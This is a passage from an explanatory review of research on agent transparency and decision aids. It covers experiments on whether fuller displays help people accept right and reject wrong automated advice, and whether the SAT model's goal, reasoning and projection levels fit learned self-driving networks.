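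Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, also cite Endsley but not the SAT model. They work on computer security, where analysts receive far more alerts than they can investigate. At the perception level, an alert shows only the suspicious event and the programs or files involved. The comprehension level adds a reconstruction of what led up to that event, and the projection level adds what happened afterwards.

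The researchers gave the information to a learned model that ranks alerts, and measured how high it ranked the alerts from attacks. They used recordings of staged attacks on two computer systems, CADETS and THEIA, and no analysts took part.

| Recording | Information | Attack alerts in the top five | Average position of attack alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Comprehension | 43% | 13.6 |
| CADETS | With projection over 60 minutes | 43% | 12.6 |
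| THEIA | Comprehension | 75% | 22.0 |
| THEIA | With projection over 40 minutes | 50% | 8.5 |

On THEIA, projection greatly improved the average position of attack alerts but pushed some of them out of the top five. An analyst with time for twenty alerts would have found every attack alert with projection and three-quarters without it. An analyst with time for only five would have done better without projection. Projecting further ahead did not steadily improve the results on either system. The researchers conclude that richer information helps only at some times and for some alerts. However, CADETS had just seven attack alerts, so a change in one or two of them makes a large difference.

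"Projection" has another meaning here. The model received a record of what happened in the 40 or 60 minutes after the alert, which Karunasingha and colleagues acknowledge is not a forecast. In a live attack, an analyst would have to wait that long for the same information while the attacker kept working.

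## Do people use decision aids better when they are shown more?

A decision aid, such as a ranked list of security alerts, recommends a choice and leaves the decision to a person. It is useful only if that person makes better decisions with it. As with the Army's agents, a fuller display works if people accept more of the right advice and also reject more of the wrong advice. A display that only makes the aid look competent will lead people to accept more of the right advice, but it will not help them reject the wrong advice.

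The numbers in this example are invented. An aid makes 100 recommendations, and 80 of them are right. People use it with a plain display and with one that explains the advice.

| Invented example | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All advice accepted | 72 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
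| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Trust in the aid (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Trust and the number of correct decisions both rise, but a person who accepted every recommendation without reading it would also get 80 right. The fuller display has made people agree with the recommendations more often without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 with the plain display and 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 with the fuller one, so people are slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong with the fuller display. Bias, written c, is −½(z(H) + z(F)), and a negative value means that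 people tend to agree with the advice. It falls from −0.29 with the plain display to −0.77 with the fuller one, so that tendency is stronger.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have reported these measures in a series of experiments. They used the SAT model to design their displays, with advice from Australian defence researchers.

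On each mission, a participant sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters. The choice is easy when the percentages are 80, 10 and 10, and hard when they are 45, 45 and 10. Rain and other conditions along a vehicle's route raise or lower its scores. An aid called the Recommender calculates which vehicle is better and offers it as Plan A, with the other as Plan B.

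The low-transparency display, which the researchers equate roughly with SAT Level 1, has a table with larger rows for the scores that matter more. The high-transparency display covers roughly all three levels. It also marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and its bar charts show which conditions the Recommender took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. Because this display adds both reasons and projections, the comparison can't separate their effects. The boundary between the levels is also unclear. Mercado and colleagues treated a chart of such weights as part of the agent's reasoning, but here the low-transparency display already shows the weights through row size.

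When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. The bar chart then lacks a symbol or contains a wrong number, and a participant can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. But the chart may also put a green border around the worse vehicle, so a participant who only glances at it sees what looks like good support for the wrong answer.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, half with each display. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender was right 75% of the time. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, where 0.01 is conventionally small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

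| Measure | With high transparency | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | higher | 0.34 |
| Rejection of wrong advice | no clear difference | – |
| Sensitivity | higher | 0.16 |
| Leaning towards agreement | stronger | 0.18 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | shorter | 0.09 |
| Workload | lower | 0.07 |
| Trust | higher | 0.05 |

This result is better than the invented example because sensitivity improved. If bias had stayed the same, higher sensitivity would also have led participants to reject more of the wrong advice. But they became more inclined to agree, which cancelled that part of the gain, so they caught no more of the Recommender's mistakes than before.

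### Telling people how sure the aid is

In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Overall, the labels made no clear difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and they did not make the high-transparency display more useful.

The students did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender's advice was labeled only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer, and reported a higher workload. Advice labeled highly confident had the opposite effects. The two labels were equally common, so the effects roughly balanced out.

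Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected it did well. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth accepting if a person has no other information. A confidence label probably helps most when it changes what the person should do.

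Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. Fifty-six students used an aid called Caskade to steer a simulated ship away from collisions, and half of them saw a confidence percentage beside its advice.

| | Without confidence rating | With confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice to turn, accepted | 74.5% | 76.2% |
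| Wrong advice to turn, accepted | 51.3% | 60.6% |

Neither difference was statistically clear, although the larger one was in the wrong direction.

The confidence ratings may be part of the reason. On the hardest problems, Caskade displayed 65–69% confidence and was right about 59% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75–80% and was always right. A student who read the ratings literally would have greatly underestimated how much the aid's reliability varied.

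### Letting people choose how much to see

People may miss mistakes because they don't study explanations they didn't ask for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, therefore let participants decide on each mission whether to see the high-transparency display, expecting them to read it more carefully if they had chosen it.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions, and the Recommender was right 80% of the time. Each mission was labeled low-risk or high-risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost participants more of their cash bonus. Participants had six seconds to look at the mission, rated its difficulty, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. They chose the display on 50 missions, and the researchers set it on the other 100.

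| | Low transparency | High transparency | Participant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Sensitivity, rejection of wrong advice and decision time did not clearly differ between the three conditions. Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of the missions, although choosing it did not make them wait, and twelve never chose it. They chose it on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). Risk made no clear difference, as they chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones.

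The second experiment dropped the risk labels and the preview, both of which might have weakened the effect of the displays, and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. The 88 students had up to 30 seconds for each mission. They accepted correct advice more often with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one (d = 0.46, where 0.5 is a medium effect) and made correct decisions slightly faster (d = 0.27). Sensitivity again showed no clear difference overall. Choosing the display did not lead to better decisions than having it all the time.

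These experiments measure the rejection of wrong advice much less precisely than the acceptance of right advice. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, 50 missions contain only ten wrong recommendations, so one decision moves a participant's rejection rate by ten percentage points. A modest improvement in rejecting wrong advice could therefore have gone undetected.

Tatasciore and colleagues partly dealt with this by combining six of the group's experiments, including these two. On average, high transparency increased sensitivity, speed, trust and acceptance of correct advice, and reduced workload. It did not clearly improve the rejection of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree with the aid. The average is more convincing than usual because it includes the group's disappointing results.

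### When do people catch the mistakes?

The Army's results were more encouraging. In both the Mercado experiment and the first RoboLeader experiment, people caught more mistakes when the agent gave reasons. Those agents were wrong in about a third of cases or more, while the Recommender was wrong in a quarter or a fifth. People may check explanations more carefully when they expect errors.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, provides some support for this. Before each block of missions, they told participants how reliable the Recommender would be. Overall, participants were no better at rejecting wrong advice with high transparency, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that it did help in the blocks where the aid was less reliable. If this pattern holds elsewhere, explanations are least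 useful for exposing errors in reliable aids, which people have the most reason to use. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only a plausible guess.

People may also treat the explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), an experiment by Loft and colleagues, higher transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but participants checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over risky missions. Loft and colleagues count both changes as benefits. Both save time, but checking matters most on risky missions, and in the same experiment high risk made people better at rejecting wrong advice.

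Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people used a decision aid less well when it was more transparent. Participants were more inclined to agree with the aid, rejected wrong advice less often and were less able to tell correct advice from wrong advice (lower sensitivity).

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* comes closest to the invented example. People judged whether others had hostile intentions, using an aid that was right 87% of the time. An explanation raised their trust from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7 but had no effect on how often they followed wrong advice. Across the two groups, people followed wrong advice 71% of the time.

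Warning people that their trust is badly matched to the aid hasn't helped either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display. The high-transparency display improved accuracy, but the instruction didn't improve it further.

Some people may find it hard to use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that high transparency improved accuracy for people with better control of their attention, but did not help those with poorer control. An average over both groups would not show this difference.

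### Explaining the aid before the task begins

Explanations can also come before the task, when nobody has a decision to make yet. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that Caskade considered the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the turn, and the collision regulations, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment, in which the aid ignored the regulations.

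The results showed the pattern that a good explanation should produce. Students accepted wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85% in the earlier experiment. They accepted correct advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule, 61% of the time, up from 48%.

But the evidence for this is weak. The aid's formula changed along with the instructions, so students may have accepted more advice because the advice was different. Each student received only four wrong recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues also give two figures, 48% and 63%, for how often people in the earlier experiment followed advice to turn left. The two figures may come from different trials, but if 63% is the fair comparison, the improvement with correct advice disappears.

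Trust again predicted behaviour poorly. Its correlation with how often students followed the aid was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in compliance. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) found that telling people about an algorithm's bias didn't change how much they trusted it, and they suggest that trust comes mainly from watching an algorithm perform. People in their experiment only observed, but the same may be true of the vehicle experiments, where participants learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. Operators in the field often can't find out so soon.

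### Novices and experts

The students in the vehicle experiments were new to the task. Paleja and colleagues compared people of different skill levels in their second Minecraft experiment, where participants built the house with the software-controlled partner instead of only watching. The outcome was the time the team took, so the experiment shows whether explanations help people work with an agent, not whether people accept the right advice. The partner's handwritten rules stood in for rules that a learned system might produce.

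Thirty people with at least 20 hours' experience of the game took part. Each first built the house alone. The building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Everyone then built the house three times with the partner: once without an explanation, once with the short phrase and once with the decision tree.

| Explanation | Novices | Experts |
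|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | faster than with no explanation | slower with explanations than without |
| Decision tree | no clear gain, and slower than with the phrase | slower with explanations than without |

In the earlier awareness experiment, only the decision tree had clearly improved people's ability to predict the partner, but it was not the explanation that helped them work. Paleja and colleagues think that the tree took novices too much effort to read during play, and that experts could already anticipate a cooperative partner, so reading anything distracted them. The experts' results fit this account, since they finished faster when they saw only the partner's rules for its own actions than when they also saw how it guessed what they were doing.

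The participants believed they were playing with three different partners, but the program was the same each time. They rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the decision tree. Novices and experts gave similar ratings, although the explanations had slowed the experts down.

These results need repeating, because the groups had 13 and 17 people and the researchers chose the dividing line between them after seeing the building times. But they agree with Xie and Yuan's takeover experiment, in which inexperienced drivers gained most from the fullest display. They also suggest that "more transparency" is too crude a description, since a phrase of a few words helped novices more than a complete account of the rules.

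### Why the reviews disagree

Three attempts to combine the evidence reached different conclusions.

| Review | Studies | How it combined them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | described results by type of task | performance and situation awareness tend to improve |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | 81 | averaged the effects | large gain in accuracy, medium gain in speed |
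| Rajabiyazdi | 10 | averaged the effects of one added type of information | can't conclude that performance improves on average |

The first is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They searched for experiments in safety-critical work published up to January 2021 and selected 17 studies from 1,714 results. Eight used the SAT model to design their displays, and at least twelve tested people who were not experts in the task.

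The results depended on the person's job. In six studies, people judged an agent's proposals. Four of these reported on both right and wrong advice, and in three of the four, people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice more often when shown more, without extra workload. People who supervised automation and stepped in when necessary also tended to do better. Results for people who only monitored it showed no clear pattern. The studies reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so a small experiment could count about as much as a large one.

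Results can change even with the same kind of expert. In one study in the review, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Operators responded faster and reported less workload when the displays showed what each component's automation was doing. When a single agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens, these benefits disappeared and the operators detected fewer problems. The extra screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

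Sargent, Walters and Wickens's 2023 meta-analysis averaged results statistically across many studies. According to Pharmer and colleagues' summary, it found that transparency improved accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and also made people depend more on the automation. The vehicle experiments suggest that some of this extra dependence may have been over-reliance on wrong advice, but the average doesn't show how much.

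Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured how well people did the task. Because the experiments added such different information, Rajabiyazdi sorted them by how many types they added. Ten compared one extra type with none. From these ten, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. This is not evidence that transparency has no effect, because with only ten varied studies the average effect could lie anywhere in a wide range.

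The choice of studies could account for much of the disagreement. A review that accepts any increase in transparency includes displays that add reasons, projections and better graphics all at once, as in the vehicle experiments. A review limited to studies that add a single type of information excludes these displays and will probably find smaller effects. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether the goal is to learn if redesigned displays tend to help or if a particular addition does.

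The choice of outcome matters at least as much. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer who counts correct decisions would record an improvement from 76 to 80, one who looks at sensitivity would record a slight decline, and one who looks at the rejection of wrong advice would record a large decline. Most experiments use aids that are right most of the time, so a display that only encourages agreement will usually appear to improve accuracy.

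The published average could be too high if studies where showing people more didn't help went unpublished. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this and lists missing or selectively reported results as another limit of the analysis.

Few of these experiments used an aid that had learned its behaviour from data. Rajabiyazdi tested one that did, which predicted from sensor readings whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. Twenty-four chemical engineering students saw a graph of how much each reading affected the prediction, a list of the program's decision rules, or both. The study found no evidence that either kind of explanation improved their decisions, trust or workload. With so few participants, it could have missed a modest benefit, but the students had relevant training and the researchers had deliberately kept the program simple enough to explain.

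## Do the three levels fit a system that has learned its behaviour?

The students in Rajabiyazdi's hydraulics experiment could at least read their program's decision rules, but many learned systems have no list of rules to read. A network that steers a car may consist of tens of millions of numbers adjusted in training. Designers have to find out which of the three kinds of information the network holds before they can design a SAT display for it.

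### What the model takes for granted

A display can show the three kinds of information only if the agent has them. The SAT model therefore assumes that the agent:

- stores goals and chooses actions to reach them;
- makes each choice for reasons it can report;
- predicts what will follow from its actions;
- has an estimate of how uncertain those predictions are.

These assumptions were safe for the Army's own agents because programmers had built the items into them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes how the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule, decides what to do. Its program ranks competing "motivators", such as completing the mission and staying able to meet later goals. It then selects an action, such as taking cover or going round an obstacle, and predicts how the action will affect its resources. One icon on the display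 showed the top motivator, so anyone who read it saw the item the choice was based on.

A display can read a BDI agent's goals, plans and beliefs in the same way, along with any forecasts and probabilities the programmers included. If any of these are wrong, the display still shows accurately what the program contains, which an operator needs to know to catch the mistake.

### A stop behind a bus, with explicit rules

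Suppose an automated car comes up behind a bus at a stop. The bus hides part of the road, and a passenger who has just got off could step out from in front of it. The car stops and waits.

A planner with explicit rules might compare the penalties for waiting and passing. In this invented example, its programmers have set a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 100,000 for hitting a person. The planner predicts that the bus will leave in 15 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 15. It estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting someone while passing, so the expected penalty for passing is 100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50, which is higher than the penalty for waiting.

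| SAT Level | What the program stores | What a screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: reach the next junction. Chosen plan: wait. | "Waiting behind the bus" |
| 2 | Bus doors open, road ahead of the bus hidden, cost of passing 50, cost of waiting 15 | "Someone may step out" |
| 3 | Bus leaves in about 15 seconds, with a range of 10 to 25 | "Moving off in 10 to 25 seconds" |

The designer doesn't have to guess at any of this. The program can even calculate what would change its decision. If the expected wait stayed the same, it would choose to pass once the chance of hitting someone fell below 15 in 100,000. A rider probably doesn't want to see that figure, but an engineer investigating a complaint might.

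### The same stop, from cameras to a path

Now suppose the car uses a network like the one in *AutoE2E* (2026), an open research model from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group. The network receives images from six cameras, covering the present and the previous 3.5 seconds, along with a detailed map, a selected route and a record of the car's recent motion. It outputs 64 pairs of values, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car should turn. A simple formula of vehicle motion converts these pairs into a path.

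The working group has not yet shown that the network can reliably drive a car, so this stop is hypothetical. If the car is travelling at 30 km/h and brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after about 4.2 seconds and 17 metres. The network's output for this stop is roughly 42 pairs with the same braking value and no turn, followed by pairs that keep the car still.

Those numbers contain no bus and no passenger. They would be identical if the car were stopping for a red light 17 metres away.

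| Information about the stop | Where a display could get it |
|---|---|
| The car's speed and position | Available from the car's sensors |
| The planned path | Available as the network's output |
| The route to the destination | Available as one of the network's inputs |
| The bus, its doors and the people nearby | Needs an added object detector |
| Where those people may walk, and how likely this is | Needs an added forecaster |
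| The purpose of the stop | May not exist as a stored item |
| The reason for waiting instead of passing | May not exist as a stored item |

The last two rows use "may" because the network's internal numbers could well reflect the open doors. If drivers in the training recordings behaved differently when the doors were open, the network could have learned the difference. But no programmer has marked any of those numbers as a goal or a reason, so a display can't look up a goal or a reason there.

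Adding a separate detector can make the car look more aware than it is, because the display can show a box around a passenger whom the driving network has ignored. Designers can reduce this risk by making the planner use the detector's results. *AutoE2E* describes an earlier system, UniAD, that links detection, tracking, forecasting and planning so that each contributes to the final path. The working group chose a smaller design without those linked stages.

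### What companies put in their cars

Commercial systems lie between these two designs, and they have moved towards the second. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla finished switching in September 2024 from handwritten driving commands to a network that handles the whole task. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the older approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi among the other companies building networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

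Waymo also trains its system end to end, so training adjusts every part of the network to reduce errors in the final driving decision. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the system still has separate parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify individual objects. Another, a slower vision-language model that handles both images and text, analyses the scene as a whole. A third uses the output of both to choose the car's path.

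Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its model produces explicit objects and road features, and predicts what other road users will do. So a display for the bus stop could show the bus, the passengers and their likely movements without an added detector or forecaster. However, these objects differ from those in older systems, where a programmer decided which facts to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Waymo's system learns how to represent each object as a list of numbers, and an engineer may not know what every number stands for.

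The reason for the stop is still missing. Waymo's vision-language model might be able to describe one, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such models too slow for real-time control. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says milliseconds matter when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car. A passenger stepping out from in front of a bus is much the same, so the fast part of the system would probably handle it.

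Waymo has a separate layer that could supply a real reason. It checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. If it rejected a path round the bus for crossing a solid line, "crossing the line is not allowed" would be the actual reason for the rejection. That reason would not explain a stop that the driving model proposed by itself and the layer accepted.

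Most of these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo promotes would favour Waymo because of its head start, while Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and Wayve may play down the separate parts in their systems to impress investors. Still, the companies agree that training now shapes most of the driving, which is what matters for the SAT model.

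### Goals: the training objective is too general

Displaying the objective that the developers used in training would not fill the gap at SAT Level 1. A network that imitates recorded driving is trained to produce a path close to the one the human driver took. This objective is the same when the car stops behind a bus, changes lanes or turns left, so displaying it would be accurate but would not explain the purpose of any particular action.

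The goal of imitating human drivers may not describe what the developers want. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA about a driving model, calls imitation "only a proxy for the true training goal", which is to capture what motivated the expert. A human driver might have waited behind the bus out of concern for the passengers or because there was no room to pass, but the network is trained on the path either way.

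Training by reward has a similar problem. Developers might reward a network for making progress and penalise it for collisions, but the reward covers the whole drive. The network may have learned to stop behind buses because stopping earned more reward overall, without storing "protect the passenger" as a goal for this stop.

The rest of SAT Level 1 fits well. The car's state comes from its sensors and the planned path comes from the network, so the screen can show both. The route also supplies a goal for the journey. A rider who sees only these will know what the car is about to do, but the Tongji experiment suggested that this may be less useful than also having a forecast.

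### Reasons: influence is not reasoning

Of the three levels, SAT Level 2, which covers the agent's reasoning, fits a learned system least well. Endsley writes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that in systems built by machine learning, "distinct logic or rules are not apparent". Even the developers often don't know which features of a situation the system uses.

Methods such as LIME and saliency maps can recover some of this by measuring which inputs affected the output. If one of them highlights the back of the bus, that shows the bus mattered, but it fits at least three explanations of the stop: the network has learned to allow for hidden pedestrians, to stay behind whatever is in its lane, or simply to stop behind buses. The attribution cannot distinguish between them, so a display that turned the highlighted patch into "Someone may step out" would be adding reasoning that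 the method had not found.

The difference matters when the car makes a mistake. A driver who believes the car allows for hidden pedestrians will expect it to slow down beside a parked lorry as well. If the car has learned to slow down only beside buses, that driver will be badly prepared when it doesn't.

Constraints, which also belong to SAT Level 2, are easier to find. In *AutoE2E*, the formula that converts the output into a path does not allow the car's speed to fall below zero, so the network can't make the car reverse. Programmers wrote that limit, and a display could report it. The map is an input to the network, but the network's output doesn't have to follow it. Even when the path stays inside a lane boundary marked on the map, the boundary may not be the reason.

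### Forecasts: the part that can be checked

A forecast can be tested without knowing how the system produced it. If a car estimates a 90% chance that the bus will leave within 30 seconds, an engineer can collect all such estimates and see how often the bus left in time. The forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases:

P(event happens | forecast is *p*) = *p*

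Events given a 90% probability should happen about 90 times in 100, with some variation due to chance. With 100 independent cases, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so a result between about 84 and 96 would be unremarkable.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If somebody steps out at 2% of bus stops, a program that always predicts 2% is calibrated, but it gives the same warning for an empty bus as for one with a crowd of children at the door. A good forecaster also has to give higher probabilities when people do step out.

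Rare hazards are harder to check. If the true chance of somebody stepping out into the car's path is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no such event in 1,000 stops. If the true chance is 1 in 5,000, the chance of seeing none is 82%. A thousand uneventful stops are therefore weak evidence about which figure is right. To estimate the 1-in-1,000 risk to within about 20%, an engineer would need around 25 events, or 25,000 stops. A large fleet can collect that many ordinary bus stops, but far fewer in snow, at night, or with a school party on board.

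The choice of event also matters. If the car waits, engineers can still observe whether a passenger steps out, but not whether the car would have hit that passenger by driving on. They would have to estimate the probability of a collision in a simulator, and the estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated passengers were.

The path itself is a weaker kind of forecast. On recorded drives, *AutoE2E*'s predicted paths were on average 0.745 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, and 2.020 metres from it at the end. These figures measure how closely the network imitates people. When the network is driving, the path is the car's own plan, so it gives little information about what anyone else will do.

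The network also outputs only one path for each set of inputs, with no probability attached. It may produce the same smooth stop whether similar scenes were common in its training or absent from it. The National Academies committee recommends research on how to show people that an AI system is near its limits, particularly when the system can't detect this itself.

The committee also separates four kinds of uncertainty, all of which are present in the bus example. The cameras can't see the road hidden by the bus (uncertain data). The bus could be at a stop or broken down (uncertain comprehension). A passenger may or may not step out (uncertain projection), and waiting may or may not be the better choice (an uncertain decision). A driver shown only a single figure such as "80% confident" couldn't tell which of these was the problem, and a driver who can see past the bus could help with only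 some of them.

Endsley is more doubtful about forecasts and argues, citing Pearl and Mackenzie, that learned systems lack the model of cause and effect needed to predict events. That would be a good reason to expect failures in unfamiliar situations, where patterns from the training data no longer hold, and to test the forecasts there. It doesn't rule out using them where they have been accurate. Engineers can't test a system's stated reason for an action in a comparable way, because they have no independent record of the true reason.

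### Reasons written by the experimenters

This difficulty did not arise in most of the experiments that support the SAT model, because researchers wrote the explanations. RoboLeader's participants read prewritten reasons, such as dense fog ahead. The Mercado experiment used a simulated agent that the Army's researchers could quickly reconfigure to show each SAT level. In the passenger studies, the messages about pedestrians and traffic lights came from scripts, and Kunze and colleagues tied their heartbeat display directly to the density of the fog.

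Scripting the explanations was a sensible way to find out whether people benefit from reasons, because a researcher comparing a display with reasons to one without them needs to control what the reasons are. Kaufman and colleagues also used scripts to test wrong explanations.

But in the experiment, the true reasons for RoboLeader's suggestions were already available, and they helped people catch the suggestions that were wrong. A learned agent's reasons might be vaguer, less reliable or only loosely connected with its suggestions, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

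There are a few exceptions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen in which displays showed in detail how machine-learning algorithms worked. People became better at monitoring the system and more willing to accept its results, though greater acceptance is good only if the results were right. Rajabiyazdi's hydraulics experiment is another exception.

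### Start from what people need

A defender of the model can answer that the levels apply to the interface rather than the software, since Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface. A rider wants to know why the car has stopped whether it runs on rules or on a neural network. Endsley takes this view of AI in general. Endsley describes learned systems as opaque but still lists what they should show: what they perceive and how they interpret it, and their projections, goals, performance and confidence.

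This reply justifies the levels as a list of requirements. Such a list gives designers a reason to add a detector or a forecaster, and it helps buyers notice when a car cannot report its uncertainty. Requirements can also change how engineers build a system. Waymo keeps explicit objects partly so that it can check its car's decisions while the car is driving, and those objects are also useful for a display.

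The transparency model doesn't supply the missing information about why the network acted. A designer given a list that includes "reason for the action" will feel pressure to provide one, and the easiest way is to write something plausible. For the stop behind the bus, it would be safer to show what the car has detected and what it forecasts, and let the rider draw the conclusion. A message such as "Bus at stop, passengers getting off, waiting" leaves out why the network stopped the car. SAFE-AI, which also starts from the user's needs, has the same limit at its second level.

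### Goals worked out from behaviour

People routinely attribute goals to each other without examining each other's brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well. On this view, the network has the goal of protecting passengers if it behaves as a system with that goal would, even if no programmer stored the goal in it.

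The claim can be tested by changing the scene in a simulator. Each of the three accounts of the stop predicts a different pattern.

| Scene | Allows for hidden pedestrians | Stays behind whatever is in its lane | Stops behind buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, broken-down bus with a clear view past it | passes | stops | stops |
| Lorry in the lane, people walking in front of it | stops | stops | passes |
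| Bus in a lay-by, lane clear, passengers getting off | slows or stops | drives on | slows or stops |

If the car passes the empty bus but stops for the other two, "allows for hidden pedestrians" is a fair description, and it lets a driver predict what the car will do beside a lorry. But a goal established this way summarises many tests. It may not explain a particular stop, and it may not hold in scenes the engineers didn't try.

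Developers of driving models already ascribe goals on a large scale. NVIDIA's model writes a short reason before it produces a path. It learned this from reasons that people and another AI model had attached to recorded drives. The labels come from a fixed list of fifteen driving decisions. *Alpamayo-R1* defines "yield" as slowing or stopping to give priority to someone such as a pedestrian, and "lead obstacle following" as keeping a safe gap to the vehicle in front. Stopping for a school bus counts as "stop for static constraints".

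A car waiting behind a bus could fit any of the three labels, and its motion might be the same under each. The labeller has to choose one using only what was visible before the driver acted, so they cannot cite a pedestrian who appeared later. This makes the labels more rigorous than free-form descriptions, but they are still informed guesses about what the driver was doing.

Even the route in the *AutoE2E* tests came partly from the driver's behaviour. The test recordings had no planned route, so software matched the whole drive to a map afterwards and gave the network the lanes the driver had used. The working group therefore warns against crediting the route information with any gain in accuracy on these tests.

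Ascribed goals can meet part of SAT Level 1, provided that the display presents them as descriptions of how the car usually behaves. They are less useful for SAT Level 2. Saying that the car stopped because it protects pedestrians explains the stop only if the car usually does protect them, and that pattern was itself inferred from stops like this one.

### The two-way model of 2018

When the Army's researchers extended the SAT model in 2018, they gave the growth of machine learning as one of their reasons. They described the new version as most relevant to agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it. In this version, the agent shows its goals, reasoning and projections, and the person can correct any of them.

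The three levels also affect one another. The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. It chooses to go to the tree first, so it predicts reaching the tree and considers only the obstacles on that route. On the way to the sign, it gets stuck in mud. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it makes getting out of the mud its new goal and plans again. It also remembers an obstruction from the first trip and avoids it on the second.

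This vehicle learns from experience, but it is still an explicit planner, with a stored goal that it can replace and a forecast that it can compare with events. The SAT model can be applied to such a system with little difficulty. It is harder to apply when training has produced the whole mapping from camera image to steering, with no separate goal or forecast to update.

Suppose the driver can see that the bus has broken down and tells the car to go round. In the planner with rules, this changes one assumption, so that passengers are no longer expected to get off. The estimated risk falls, the planner compares its options again, and the car passes. A network that accepts only images, a map and a route cannot take the driver's message as input. Its developers could add examples of broken-down buses to the training data, but the correction would arrive months late and might change how the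 car behaves behind other buses.

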